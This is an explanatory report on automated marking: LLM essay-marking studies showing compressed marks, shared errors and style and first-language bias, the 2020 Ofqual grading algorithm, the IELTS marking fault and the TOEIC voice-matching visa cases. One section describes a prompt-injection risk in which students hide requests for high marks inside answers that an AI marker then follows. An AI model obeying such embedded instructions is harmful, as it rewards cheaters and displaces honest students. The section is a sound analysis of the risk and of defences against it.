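All three models spread their marks less widely than lecturers did. Where lecturers' marks for two assignments differed by 10, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. Two essays that a lecturer marked at 55 and 75 would be five or six marks apart under the models, quite possibly in the same degree class.

| Lecturer's mark | Software's mark compared with the lecturer's, on average |
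|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 higher |
| 50 to 59 | 2.9 higher |
| 60 to 64 | 1.7 lower |
| 65 to 69 | 3.9 lower |
| 70 or above | 11.9 lower |

A student who writes consistently good essays would lose most from this, because the software would mark down nearly all of them. Under human marking, a student who gets a harsh lecturer on one module may get a generous one on the next.

Part of the pattern would appear even if the software marked perfectly. Lecturers make random errors, so some of the essays with the highest marks were marked too generously, and a perfect marker would give those less. If 60% of the variation in lecturers' marks reflected the quality of the work, a 10-mark gap between lecturers' marks would correspond to a true gap of 6 marks on average. The models' gap of 2.5 to 3 marks is well below that, so lecturers' errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Measuring exactly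 how much they explain would require several independent marks for each assignment, but each had only one, which the university had already moderated.

Other researchers have also found that models compress the range of marks. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, tested five models on 67 essays from an Italian master's course in psychology. The human marks ran from 19 to 30 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The models' standard deviations were between 0.6 and 0.8, and Claude 3.5 gave no essay an average below 28. No model's agreement with the human markers was clearly better than chance. The study is small and most of its models are now old. The human marks were also bunched near the top, which makes a high QWK hard to reach, and the university kept no record showing how closely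 its two markers agreed.

Compression is hard to remove even when it is known about. Corsi and colleagues warned the models about it in the prompt, but this improved none of them and made Claude slightly less accurate. They then tried correcting the marks afterwards, using the 153 assignments they had set aside. Claude was too harsh overall, and adding 3.9 marks to every assignment cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 marks. Restoring the full spread meant stretching the marks by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.1, depending on the university, which also enlarged the software's errors on individual essays. Claude's QWK improved from 0.39 to 0.49, so the correction would look successful to a university that checked only QWK, but its average error rose to 7.6 marks, which was worse than before any correction.

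### Mistakes that a second model repeats

A second human marker can compensate for an unreliable first one to the extent that their errors are unrelated. But all three models were wrong in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would have expected 18.8% if the models' errors had been independent. Averaging the models' marks was no more accurate than using the best single model at each university, although it didn't require knowing in advance which model that would be.

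Lecturers' mistakes inflate the 63.4%. If a lecturer gives 72 to an essay that deserves 66, three models that correctly give it 66 are all counted as marking too low. Some of the shared error may therefore be the lecturers'. The models agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Met, where they agreed least with the lecturers. Either the models made the same mistakes on that work or the lecturers marked it erratically, and a university would need to find out which before treating agreement between models as reassuring.

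Running the same model again would not correct most errors either. The researchers had each model mark 165 of the assignments five times. Claude put about 98% of them in the same degree class every time, Gemini about 99% and GPT 87%. GPT's inconsistency would matter to a student near a class boundary. But most of the error repeated each time, so a student who asked for a re-mark by the same software would usually get the same wrong mark.

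The models' confidence scores did not show which marks were wrong. Each model gave a score with every mark, but Claude's was 62 out of 100 more than half the time, and GPT's was slightly higher when its error was larger. If a university had asked lecturers to check only the marks with low confidence scores, it would have been choosing marks almost at random.

### Marks for style

The models' marks depended much more than the lecturers' on how an assignment was written, which suggests that lecturers' inconsistency was not the only source of the models' shared errors. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, spelling errors and word count. The models' combined marks were reliably linked to 20 of these features, compared with five for the lecturers' marks.

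Counting links exaggerates the difference, because averaging three models removes some random variation and makes weak links easier to detect. A fairer comparison is how much of the variation in marks can be explained by the features and the university the work came from. Together they explain 11% for lecturers and between 32% and 37% for each model on its own. Random error in the lecturers' marks lowers their figure, but even if half the variation in their marks were random, they would explain only about 22% of the rest.

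Most of the features that influenced the software's marks influenced lecturers' marks in the same direction, but less strongly. The exceptions were measures of sentence complexity and reading difficulty. All three models gave higher marks to more complex writing, but complexity made no detectable difference to lecturers' marks, so students could lose marks for writing plainly if software marked their work.

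The pattern was strong at Cambridge and Manchester Met but not at Nottingham, where more than half of the features were at least as closely linked to lecturers' marks as to the software's. These links are also correlations, so the software may not be rewarding vocabulary itself. Students with a wide vocabulary may also understand psychology better, and the software could be rewarding that knowledge.

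### First language

A preference for certain kinds of writing would be especially unfair if it favoured students from some backgrounds. In the largest recent test of this, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) further trained Gemma 3, a language model that anyone can download, on 480 marked essays from the TOEFL English test. The model then marked 12,100 other TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 first languages. Human raters had already sorted those essays into low, medium and high bands.

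Within each band, the model gave higher marks to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale that goes up to 5, the average gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. Of the essays that human raters had put in the high band, the model marked down 14% of those by German speakers and 48% of those by Japanese speakers. It also compressed marks overall, raising 42% of low-band essays and lowering 27% of high-band ones.

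Uneven training data does not seem to be the cause. The training essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model marked Korean speakers harshly and Spanish speakers slightly generously. Gayed suggests that the model may react to habits of sentence structure or organisation that come from a writer's first language. Gayed's other explanation is that the European writers may have been better within each band, since each band covers a range of scores and the public data do not include the exact scores.

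The second explanation probably accounts for some of the gap. Human raters put 43% of the European essays in the high band and 22% of the East Asian ones, so the European essays in the medium band were probably nearer the top of it. If each group's scores follow a bell curve that matches its share of low and high essays, this would produce a gap of about 0.1 points in the medium band, compared with the 0.33 that Gayed found. Mistakes by the human raters could explain some of the remainder. An exam board would still have good reason to worry about any gap left after that, because it cannot fix a penalty on one group by moving a grade boundary.

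Models that work only from a prompt may have a similar problem. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark about 5,600 essays by American school students. In a separate session, they asked it to guess from each essay whether the writer was a native English speaker. Among students whose background it guessed correctly, its marking errors were larger for non-native than native speakers, but there was little difference where it guessed wrongly or was unsure.

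The model may simply mark less fluent essays less accurately, and those are also the essays whose writers it would most easily recognise as non-native speakers. The findings therefore do not show that it recognised these writers and treated them unfairly. Its guesses about who was a native speaker were right about 82% of the time, whereas calling everyone a native speaker would have been right 90% of the time. Five of the six sets of essays contained between 26 and 60 non-native speakers each, so the evidence comes mostly from the sixth. Yang and colleagues mainly report the size of the errors, so it is unclear how often non-native speakers got marks that were too low.

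Some tests find no difference. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of software for marking French certification essays, found no overall bias by sex or by the language test-takers used. It did find a small language bias among essays on which the human raters had agreed only weakly, but this did not recur in a separate set of essays. An earlier study of GPT-4 that Yang and colleagues cite also found no significant difference by first language or sex. The effect seems to depend on the model and the exam, so an exam board would have to test its own system.

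These are mostly tests of writing, so an examiner has good reason to consider a student's English. A first-language gap would be harder to defend in GCSE biology, where the mark scheme mainly rewards knowledge of the subject.

### Dialect, sex and ethnicity

There is less evidence on dialect than on first language. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the case of students who express a correct idea in colloquial language. It tested how writing style affected grading by two openly available models and found a sharp contrast between objective and subjective tasks. A program that marked down informal English in essays could disadvantage speakers of regional and minority dialects, even without any information about who they were.

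The evidence on sex is more reassuring, at least for marks. Yang and colleagues found little or no difference between boys and girls in most of their comparisons. GPT-4o usually declined to guess a writer's sex from an essay. Feedback may still differ by sex, however. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that models commented differently on essays depending on whether the text suggested a male or female writer. Comments to girls more often told them what to avoid, while comments to boys more often suggested what they could develop.

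*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of research, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical pieces of writing different marks depending on the race, social class and type of school that the prompt gave for the writer. ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and an exam board could avoid this particular problem by not telling the software who the student is, though anonymity offers less protection if the software is biased by the writing itself.

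### Are examiners any fairer?

These studies mostly can't show whether software is more prejudiced than human markers, because Gayed, like Yang and colleagues, treats the human marks as correct. If the TOEFL raters were too generous to Korean speakers, a fair program would look harsh. A program could also look fair because it exactly copied the raters' prejudice against those speakers.

People do have biases that affect students. The selectors at St George's are a UK example, although they were choosing applicants rather than marking anonymous scripts. GCSE examiners do not see names or schools, but they see how a student writes. In the three-university study, lecturers gave lower marks to work with more spelling and grammar errors. Presentation was a marking criterion at all three universities, so some penalty was legitimate. The study did not test whether the penalty was too large for dyslexic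 students or those writing in a second language.

*The ethics of deploying large language models in high stakes automarking* compares software with examiners working under an exam board's usual checks, and argues that the examiners have more potential to be trustworthy. The journal's publisher owns Cambridge OCR, which depends on human examiners, but there is a statistical reason to take the argument seriously. Splitting an exam paper among many examiners reduces the effect of any one examiner's prejudice or harshness, but not the effect of a prejudice they all share.

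Software has the advantage that researchers can test it much more thoroughly than they can test examiners. They could have it mark thousands of answers, each with the same content written in standard English, in dialect and with the typical mistakes of a second-language writer. Examiners given the same test would notice the repetition and get tired. A board might therefore find a bias in its software that it would never have detected in its examiners, and the software would look worse because it had been tested more thoroughly.

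### Padding and hidden instructions

Students can also cause errors on purpose. The simplest way is to pad an answer with material that doesn't deserve a mark. Critics of essay-scoring software complained about this long before language models existed. Gaggioli and colleagues describe earlier systems that students could trick because the software relied on features such as length and vocabulary.

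Language models are harder to fool with nonsense, but the three-university study gives some reason for concern, because the software gave higher marks to longer assignments with more information in them. Lecturers did too, by a slightly larger amount. This does not prove that padding raises marks from either, because longer assignments often contain more good material.

Students could practise this kind of writing on the marker itself if their university used a publicly available model. In a 2025 survey by HEPI that Corsi and colleagues cite, 88% of UK undergraduates said they had used generative AI in preparing assessed work. A student who kept revising a draft to raise its mark might end up with a better essay, or just with the kind of complicated sentences to which the models in the study gave higher marks.

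Language models are vulnerable to hidden instructions in a way that examiners are not. A model receives the mark scheme and the student's answer as text, and it may treat a sentence in the answer as a command. A student could include a request for a high mark, possibly where a human reader would not see it. An examiner who noticed the request would report it, but software might follow it, and the resulting error could be far larger than the few marks at stake in most marking disputes.

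Suppose 1% of the 500,000 students in the earlier example gained 10 marks this way. About 1,200 of them would get a grade they did not deserve. If the board then adjusted the boundary to keep the pass rate the same, about as many honest students would miss the grade. Ordinary marking error affects more students, but here the students who cheated would be the ones to benefit.

Exam boards and universities can make hidden instructions harder to use by giving the software only the text a human reader would see, searching answers for anything addressed to the marker, and treating attempts as malpractice. Handwritten exams have fewer places to hide text than coursework files. Padding and ornate sentences are harder to deal with because using them breaks no rules.

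## The 2020 exam-grading algorithm

The best-known failure of automated grading in the UK came in summer 2020, after ministers cancelled exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. Exam boards in England worked out A-level grades with a statistical formula that Ofqual had chosen. It combined teachers' rankings of their students with the results of earlier students at the same school. The formula was not machine learning, and it did not mark any student's answers. The boards issued the grades on 13 August, and Ofqual abandoned them four days later.

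### Teachers' grades and rankings

Schools and colleges sent the exam boards two judgements about each student in each subject. One was a centre assessment grade, the school's best judgement of what the student would have got in the exam (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021, *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*). The other was the student's rank among everyone taking the subject there. Ofqual wanted the rankings because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

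The teachers' grades were much higher than normal results. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the share of A-level entries at grade A or above would have risen from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%, and the share at A* from 7.7% to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would perform on a good day. That can be reasonable for each student but still produce too many high grades overall. If every student in a class of 20 has a one in five chance of a bad day, about four will probably have one, but the teacher cannot know which and so marks nobody down.

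Some schools were also more generous than others, and there had been no time to train teachers to a common standard. Ofqual's main argument for adjusting the grades, a process called statistical standardisation, was that students at cautious schools would otherwise lose out to students at generous ones. Ministers had also instructed Ofqual to keep national results similar to those of earlier years as far as possible.

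Ofqual compared 11 methods and chose the Direct Centre Performance model, which was among the most accurate in the tests. Four exam boards could run it in the same way without much computing, and Ofqual thought it would be easy to explain.

### The formula

For each subject at each school, the formula predicted what share of the 2020 students would get a given grade or better:

P = c + r × (q − p)

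- P is the predicted share of the school's 2020 students with that grade or better.
- c is the share of the school's earlier students who got that grade or better, over the previous three years for A levels.
- q is the share that would be expected from the 2020 students' GCSE results, if they progressed as similar students did nationally.
- p is the share that would be expected from the earlier students' GCSE results, worked out in the same way.
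- r is the share of students whose GCSE results the exam boards could trace. The boards calculated it for the 2020 students and for the earlier ones, and used the lower figure.

To find q and p, the boards divided students nationally into ten groups by their average GCSE score and looked at how each group had done in the subject. In Ofqual's illustration, 78.6% of students in the top group got an A or better, compared with 1.1% in the bottom group. The boards then applied these percentages to the students in a class to predict its results.

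The difference between q and p measures how much stronger or weaker the 2020 students were on arrival than the earlier ones. If a school's students regularly did better than their GCSEs suggested, the school kept that advantage because it was already part of c. If the boards could not trace any GCSE results, r was 0 and the prediction was the school's past results.

The boards then assigned the predicted grades in the teachers' rank order, from top to bottom. A student's own GCSE results could slightly change the prediction for the whole class, but they did not determine that student's grade. The centre assessment grade determined a student's grade only in small classes.

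### How a student in a class of 20 could fail

Suppose a college has 20 students taking an A level. Over the previous three years, 60 students took it there and four failed. The boards can trace GCSE results for 57 of the 60 earlier students (95%) and 18 of the current 20 (90%), so r is 0.9. The 2020 students have better GCSEs than the earlier ones, so q is higher than p at every grade.

| Grade or better | Earlier results (c) | Expected of earlier students (p) | Expected of 2020 students (q) | Prediction (P) | Places in the rank order given this grade |
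|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5.0% | 6% | 8% | 6.8% | 1 |
| A | 20.0% | 22% | 26% | 23.6% | 2 to 5 |
| B | 45.0% | 46% | 51% | 49.5% | 6 to 10 |
| C | 70.0% | 71% | 76% | 74.5% | 11 to 15 |
| D | 85.0% | 88% | 91% | 87.7% | 16 to 18 |
| E | 93.3% | 96% | 97% | 94.2% | 19 |
| U (fail) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 |

For grade E, the calculation is 93.3 + 0.9 × (97 − 96), or 94.2%. Of 20 students, that is 18.8, which rounds to 19 passes, so the student ranked 20th fails. The teachers may have expected that student to get a D, perhaps correctly. The student fails because a ranking always puts someone last and because four people at the same college failed in earlier years.

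In a class of this size, the student in last place fails unless the formula predicts a pass rate of at least 97.5%. If the GCSE adjustment made no difference, two failures among the 60 earlier students would be enough to bring the prediction below that. Similarly, the best student can get an A* only if the formula predicts that at least 2.5% of the class will. At a college where nobody had got an A* in three years, an exceptional student would have needed classmates with much better GCSEs than their predecessors to get one. In Ofqual's own worked example, which used a class of 35, the student in last place also got a U.

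These grades were still provisional. The boards placed every student in the country on a scale with 100 points for each grade, according to how comfortably the student had qualified for their provisional grade. The boards then moved the national grade boundaries to bring each subject's results into line with a national prediction. The student in 20th place would have about 43 points, and the provisional boundary for an E would be 100, so the boundary would have to fall by more than half a grade for that student to get an E.

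### Why small classes did better

Past results are a poor guide when only a few students have taken a subject, so the boards relied partly or wholly on teachers' grades for small classes. They measured class size with a type of average called the harmonic mean, which stays low if either the current entry or the past entry is small:

H = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ number of students in 2020 + 0.5 ÷ number of earlier students)

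If H was below 5, the students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the formula decided the results. In between, the boards combined the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − H) ÷ 10. The class of 20 above has an H of 30, so its teachers' grades had no weight. Among A-level classes that had stayed the same size for four years, those with up to three students got their teachers' grades, and those with four to nine got a combination.

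Ofqual knew this would raise results in subjects with many small classes. It could have kept the national figures level by lowering the grades of students in larger classes, but it decided that would be unfair to them and let overall results rise. Among A-level students with traceable GCSEs, the share getting an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin, 17.5 in music and 15.8 in German. In maths, where most classes were large, it was only 0.4 points above.

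### How accurate the formula was

Ofqual tested the formula by using earlier years' data to predict the known 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were right or one grade out, after Ofqual excluded schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. Only 12 of the 22 GCSE subjects tested reached that level, although English language, English literature and maths all reached at least 99%. Ofqual had fewer years of past results to work with for GCSEs, which probably made the method look slightly worse than it was.

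Ofqual argued that the formula was about as likely to give a student the right grade as ordinary marking was to give them the definitive grade. The formula compares less well if grades that were wrong by one are also counted. Ordinary marking was within one grade more than 95% of the time in every qualification in the 2018 study, but in the 2020 tests the formula was within one grade 90% of the time or less in four of the A-level subjects and ten of the GCSEs.

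Ofqual's tests also relied on the rank orders being correct. Schools had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual could not measure how often teachers would put students in the wrong order. This gap was serious because, once the formula had set the number of each grade, a student's place in the rank order decided their grade. Even if teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting grades, they still make mistakes, so the real grades were probably less accurate than the test results indicated.

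Ofqual checked whether the formula was less accurate for schools with particular kinds of students, and found mostly small effects. In GCSE English language, for example, it slightly underestimated results at schools with a high proportion of girls. At about 8% of schools, the predicted share of students getting a grade 4 or above could have been more than one percentage point too low for this reason. The check looked for errors in a school's overall results, so it could not detect cases where a school had the right number of As but the wrong students received them.

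### Results day

The formula lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers in England submitted, raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. It lowered about 281,000 grades in total, most by one grade but about 25,000 by two or more.

Teachers had expected 0.3% of A-level entries to fail, or about 2,200, but after standardisation 1.8% failed, or about 12,900. That was still lower than the 2.5% that failed in 2019, so the formula's figure was probably closer than the teachers' to the number that would have failed in an exam, although the formula could not identify which students would have failed.

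Nationally, the share of entries graded A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019. The increase varied a good deal between types of school.

| Type of school or college | A or above, 2018 | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change since 2019 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Selective state school | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
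| Academy | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Comprehensive | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |
| Other | 23.6% | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 |

Many people saw these figures as evidence that the formula favoured private schools. The most likely reason is how it treated small classes, since private schools tend to have more of them, while sixth-form colleges often teach a subject to a hundred students or more. Private schools also started from a much higher level, so the gap between their gains and those of comprehensives looks much smaller in proportion. The share of top grades grew by about 11% at private schools and about 10% at comprehensives. Sixth-form colleges did badly on either measure, and their results were lower than in 2018.

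Ofqual concluded that the process had not introduced bias, because the gaps between richer and poorer students were similar to those in earlier years. But Ofqual was not trying to reduce existing gaps, and its analysis could not show whether an able student at a struggling school had got the right grade.

### Appeals, legal threats and the reversal

Students had few ways to challenge their grades. Only the school or college could appeal to the exam board, mainly on the grounds that somebody had used the wrong data or applied the method incorrectly. Shortly before results day, Ofqual also agreed to consider appeals from schools whose earlier students were a poor guide to the current ones. But nobody could appeal against the teachers' ranking of students, and there was no exam script to re-mark.

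Students supported by the campaign groups Foxglove and the Good Law Project threatened to take Ofqual to court. They argued, among other things, that Ofqual had a legal duty to make sure grades reflected what each student knew and could do, and that the formula graded schools instead. They also relied on data protection rules about automated decisions. Ofqual maintained that the decisions were not automated, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part in them. Ofqual changed course before a court ruled on either argument.

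On 17 August Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades, which left earlier guidance such as its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) out of date. Students would now get their centre assessment grade unless the formula had given them a higher one. The same rule applied to GCSEs, whose results were due three days later. In its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021), Ofqual accepts that the original approach "did not command public confidence" and records that its then chair, Roger Taylor, apologised publicly.

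The decision raised at least 39% of A-level grades from those issued on results day. At least 37.7% of entries now received an A or better, because that was the share in the teachers' grades and no final grade could be lower than the teacher's. By then, universities had spent four days filling places based on the lower grades.

### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The other three nations had similar problems. Each used its own formula, but all combined teachers' grades and rankings with earlier results. Scotland published its results first, on 4 August, and went back to teachers' grades a week later. Wales and Northern Ireland did the same later that month.

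The methods differed in how much they relied on students' own results. A levels in Wales and Northern Ireland still included AS exams, which many students had sat the year before. In England, AS levels no longer counted towards the A level, and far fewer students took them. The AS results should have made grades in Wales and Northern Ireland more defensible, but those grades were still withdrawn. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that all four approaches had failed to win public confidence.

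### Was the formula unfair?

Critics of the formula had a good case that it was unfair to individuals by design. A student's hard work during the year could raise their grade only by moving them above a classmate, and could not increase the number of As in the class. In an ordinary year, any number of students at one school can get an A.

The formula also left little room for unusual years. Suppose each student in the class of 20 had a one in 20 chance of failing. On average one would fail each year, but everyone would pass in about 36% of years (0.95 to the power of 20). The formula would fail someone every year. Ofqual found this effect in its tests on GCSE English language, where schools' results varied more between 2018 and 2019 than the predictions did. It took this as reassurance that the formula would not widen the gaps between groups of students. But students in an unusually good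 year group would get lower grades than they would have earned.

Ofqual argued that using teachers' grades instead would also be unfair. Teachers' grades were far more generous than any previous year's results, and some schools had been more generous than others. A student whose teachers had tried to predict exam results honestly could lose a university place to one whose teachers had been optimistic. Students who had sat exams in 2019 would also be competing for jobs and places with people graded more leniently. The reversal made this worse by correcting only the mistakes that had disadvantaged students.

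The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS calls for more clarity on 2021 exam grade plans* (2021) raised a similar concern when exams were cancelled for a second year. The government planned to use teachers' grades with no statistical adjustment, which the society thought put quality control at risk. The society had also been one of the main critics of the 2020 process, so it was not simply objecting to teachers deciding grades.

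Both arguments are persuasive because they are about different kinds of fairness. The formula was reasonably good at keeping national results stable and correcting for schools that graded generously, but it was much less suitable for deciding an individual student's grade, which is what students needed it to do. Teachers at least knew the students they were grading, but their grades were less comparable between schools. Replacing one set of grades with the other could not make up for the missing exams.

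### The 2021 review

The Royal Statistical Society asked for an independent review, and the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, published one in March 2021. The review looked at why the public had rejected the results in all four nations. It did not assess whether individual students had got the right grades or whether ministers should have chosen a different policy.

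The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the regulators had acted with integrity in very difficult circumstances, and that public trust in any formula would have been hard to win. However, it also found that they had been too confident that a model could predict a single grade for each student while maintaining national standards and treating every group fairly. They had not explained the uncertainty well enough or consulted a wide enough range of statisticians. They published the full method only on results day, partly because they were still developing it and partly because they feared that schools would change the grades they submitted.

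The review's criticism of the checks is the most relevant to automated marking. The regulators had examined the results mainly in bulk, and people had looked at few individual grades before results day. Appeals were supposed to deal with any problems afterwards. But news reports quickly focused on students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions. The review said this was foreseeable, and thought the regulators should have looked into such cases as part of their checks.

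The review raised the concern that public bodies would now avoid useful statistical models for fear of a similar backlash, and cited the education secretary's promise to put trust "in teachers rather than algorithms" in 2021. Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, complains in its *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) that public debate swings between "blind optimism" about algorithms and "complete rejection" of them.

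### What applies to AI marking

The Office for Statistics Regulation says its findings apply to AI as well as to simpler formulas, and some clearly do. Ofqual's tests left out teachers' mistakes in ranking students, although the grades depended on those rankings. An exam board would make a similar mistake if it tested AI on typed answers and then used it to mark scans of handwritten scripts. The board should test the whole process, including the people who check the marks, and measure the size of errors in individual grades as well as averages.

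The case for checking unusual results before releasing them also applies to AI marking. Spending 15 minutes on each of the roughly 25,000 A-level grades that the formula lowered by two or more would have taken about 6,300 hours, or one week's work for about 160 people. Those reviewers would have had only mock exams, coursework and teachers' opinions to go on. A person checking an AI mark would have the student's answers, so the check should be more reliable. A proper appeal would also be easier to run, because another examiner could re-mark the script.

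The main objection to the 2020 formula does not apply to AI marking, because the software assesses what each student has written. A strong answer from a student at a weak school can still get a high mark, and the school has no fixed number of As. However, an exam board that used schools' past results to correct the software's marks would risk repeating the 2020 mistake.

In 2020, exam boards had no scripts to mark. Now they can keep using examiners while they test marking software, and can delay its introduction if the results are poor, so a rushed launch would be much harder to excuse.

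AI marking is harder to defend than the 2020 algorithm in one respect. After Ofqual published its formula, anyone with the right data could work out why a student had failed, and critics soon found the formula's weaknesses. Language models are too opaque to check this way, so an exam board would have to find most of their faults by testing them.

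## Scoring and checking failures in live tests

Even software that only compares answers with an answer key can give wrong marks for years before anyone notices. This happened with IELTS, an English test that people take to study, work or settle in another country. Two other failures, in detecting cheating in another English test and in scoring school essays in Massachusetts, involved more complicated software, and in both cases people were also checking its output.

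### Two years of wrong IELTS marks

IELTS has four parts. Examiners mark the writing and speaking, and software marks the listening and reading. Candidates get a score from 0 to 9, in half-point steps, for each part and for the whole test. According to Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026), one system holds the questions and sends the candidate's answers and the answer key to a second system, which marks the answers and sends the marks back.

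Between August 2023 and September 2025, data became garbled in transit between the two systems. The problem affected four types of on-screen question in which candidates fill gaps in sentences with words from a list. Sometimes the answer key arrived in the wrong order. If the right words for two gaps were "river" and "bridge", the marking system might have "bridge" as the answer to the first gap, and a candidate who got both right would score nothing. The software was also supposed to ignore accents and umlauts, but in some circumstances it gave 0 for a correct answer that contained one.

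Cambridge English, which runs the test, discovered the errors in September 2025 when it fixed a fault in its error monitoring. It told Ofqual on 8 September.

| | Tests | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Processed in the period | 7,786,614 | 100% |
| At least one wrong mark | 93,865 | 1.2% |
| Wrong score for a part or overall | 63,216 | 0.8% |
| Overall score too low | 20,602 | 0.26% |
| Overall score too high | 1,115 | 0.01% |

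(Ofqual's press release describes the 93,865 as "responses", but they must be tests. Taking away the 30,649 tests whose scores did not change leaves exactly 63,216.)

All but two of the errors in overall scores were half a point. That can still decide whether a candidate meets a university's entry requirement, and someone who missed a place by that margin in 2023 might have given up. On the European scale of language ability, 2,740 tests moved to a different level. The affected candidates included 1,108 who had taken the version approved for UK visas. In four cases the error affected whether someone qualified for a visa, and all four later retook the test and met the requirement. Ofqual saw no evidence of serious harm from other organisations' use of the wrong results, but it warns that nobody could fully check how they had used them.

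Cambridge English first planned to raise every score that was too low but lower only some of those that were too high. Ofqual objected, and in October the company agreed to correct them all. It emailed candidates in November and December, more than two years after the earliest affected tests, and offered each a refund or a free resit. It paid 26,246 refunds and provided 1,145 resits. According to Ofqual's notice, the company upheld two of 19 complaints about missed opportunities and paid compensation for those two, though IELTS's *Ofqual enforcement action* (2026) could be read as saying that it upheld all 19. Cambridge English spent over £6 million on putting things right, and Ofqual fined it £875,000.

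Poor management allowed the software to give the wrong marks. An independent audit traced the fault to a modernisation programme that began in 2019. Cambridge English accepted that it had made changes without adequate planning, documentation or testing. In 2020, after an earlier problem with answer keys, it had assured Ofqual that its marking systems were robust.

The system used no machine learning, so Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker did not apply to it. Anyone could have read the marking rules without finding the fault, which was in the data the system received.

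### Voice recognition and the TOEIC visa cases

In February 2014 the BBC's Panorama programme filmed organised cheating at two UK centres for TOEIC, an English test that the Home Office accepted for visas. Fluent speakers took the speaking test in candidates' places, and staff read out answers to the multiple-choice papers. ETS, the organisation behind the test, then used software to search its recordings for voices that appeared under more than one candidate's name. The software, which played no part in marking, was meant to identify candidates who had used a stand-in.

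The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) describes how the search worked. ETS ran the software on 66,471 tests from the UK and abroad and found a possible match in 58,464. Two trained listeners then checked each match independently. They confirmed 33,735 and had at least some doubt about the other 24,729 (42%), so they were clearly not just approving the software's matches. Finally, ETS looked at the pattern of results at each test centre and reclassified some tests to fit it.

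ETS classed 33,663 UK tests as invalid and 22,476 as questionable, and cleared 2,222, so 96% of UK tests were under suspicion (the National Audit Office gives 97% because it added two rounded percentages). The listeners' doubts therefore rarely led ETS to clear anyone in the UK. ETS also listed 462 more invalid tests worldwide than the listeners had confirmed, so it may have accused some people of using a stand-in because of where they took the test.

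The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results, told them to leave the country immediately and did not let them retake the test. People with questionable results could stay until their visas ran out, but needed a new test and an interview to extend them.

### How many people did ETS wrongly accuse?

Nobody measured how often both listeners confirmed a wrong match. ETS could have done so by mixing in recordings known to come from different people, much as exam boards mix seeds into live marking. It had never used the software on TOEIC, and it ran no pilot or control group. Five civil servants visited ETS in June 2014, but none was an expert in voice recognition. The Home Office kept revoking visas for two years before it asked an expert how reliable the evidence was.

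An expert working for the National Union of Students suggested in 2015 that the process could have wrongly identified up to 2,000 people. He thought the software might be wrong in up to 20% of cases and the human check in up to 30%. He appears to have multiplied the two rates, since 20% of 30% of 33,663 is about 2,020. In 2016 the Home Office's own expert put the error rate at substantially less than 1%, or fewer than about 340 tests. He started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on a different ETS test, and argued that the listeners must have reduced it much further because they had rejected 42% of the matches.

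A high rejection rate is weaker evidence than he suggested, because it could mean that the software was producing many wrong matches. Suppose 10,000 matches were wrong and each listener mistakenly confirmed one in ten of them. Both listeners would confirm about 100 of the same wrong matches if their mistakes were unrelated, but it could be 1,000 if the same poor recordings misled them both.

Even the higher estimate is only 6% of the invalid tests, so the experts were not disputing that cheating was widespread. There was plenty of other evidence for it. About 92% of the people with invalid results had scores that indicated fluent English, and by April 2019 courts had convicted 25 people of organising the fraud. At three Manchester colleges controlled by one criminal group, ETS cleared none of the 2,039 tests.

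But the National Audit Office also found oddities that the Home Office had not investigated. In 100 of the invalid speaking tests, the score was too low for study in the UK, which is strange if the candidate had paid a fluent speaker to take it. ETS had also wrongly listed about 6,000 people as UK nationals. A letter accusing one student said he had taken the test in Leicester. His bank records showed he was in London that day, but he was told this proved nothing, because a stand-in could have taken the test for him.

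By March 2019 at least 11,356 people with invalid or questionable results had left the UK, 2,468 of them by enforced removal, although some may have left for unrelated reasons. People with these results had won 3,714 appeals and the Home Office had won 5,563. Many people won on human rights grounds such as family life, so the 40% success rate is not an error rate. The Home Office analysed its reasons for losing in only the first 385 cases. The person had proved their innocence in 17% of these cases, and cheating was not proven in another 57%.

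### What the courts decided

The courts became more confident in the evidence over time. In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal held that the Home Office had enough evidence to require an answer from the two people accused, but found "multiple frailties" in that evidence and ruled that the Home Office had not proved dishonesty. In 2019 a parliamentary group called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe", as quoted in EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022).

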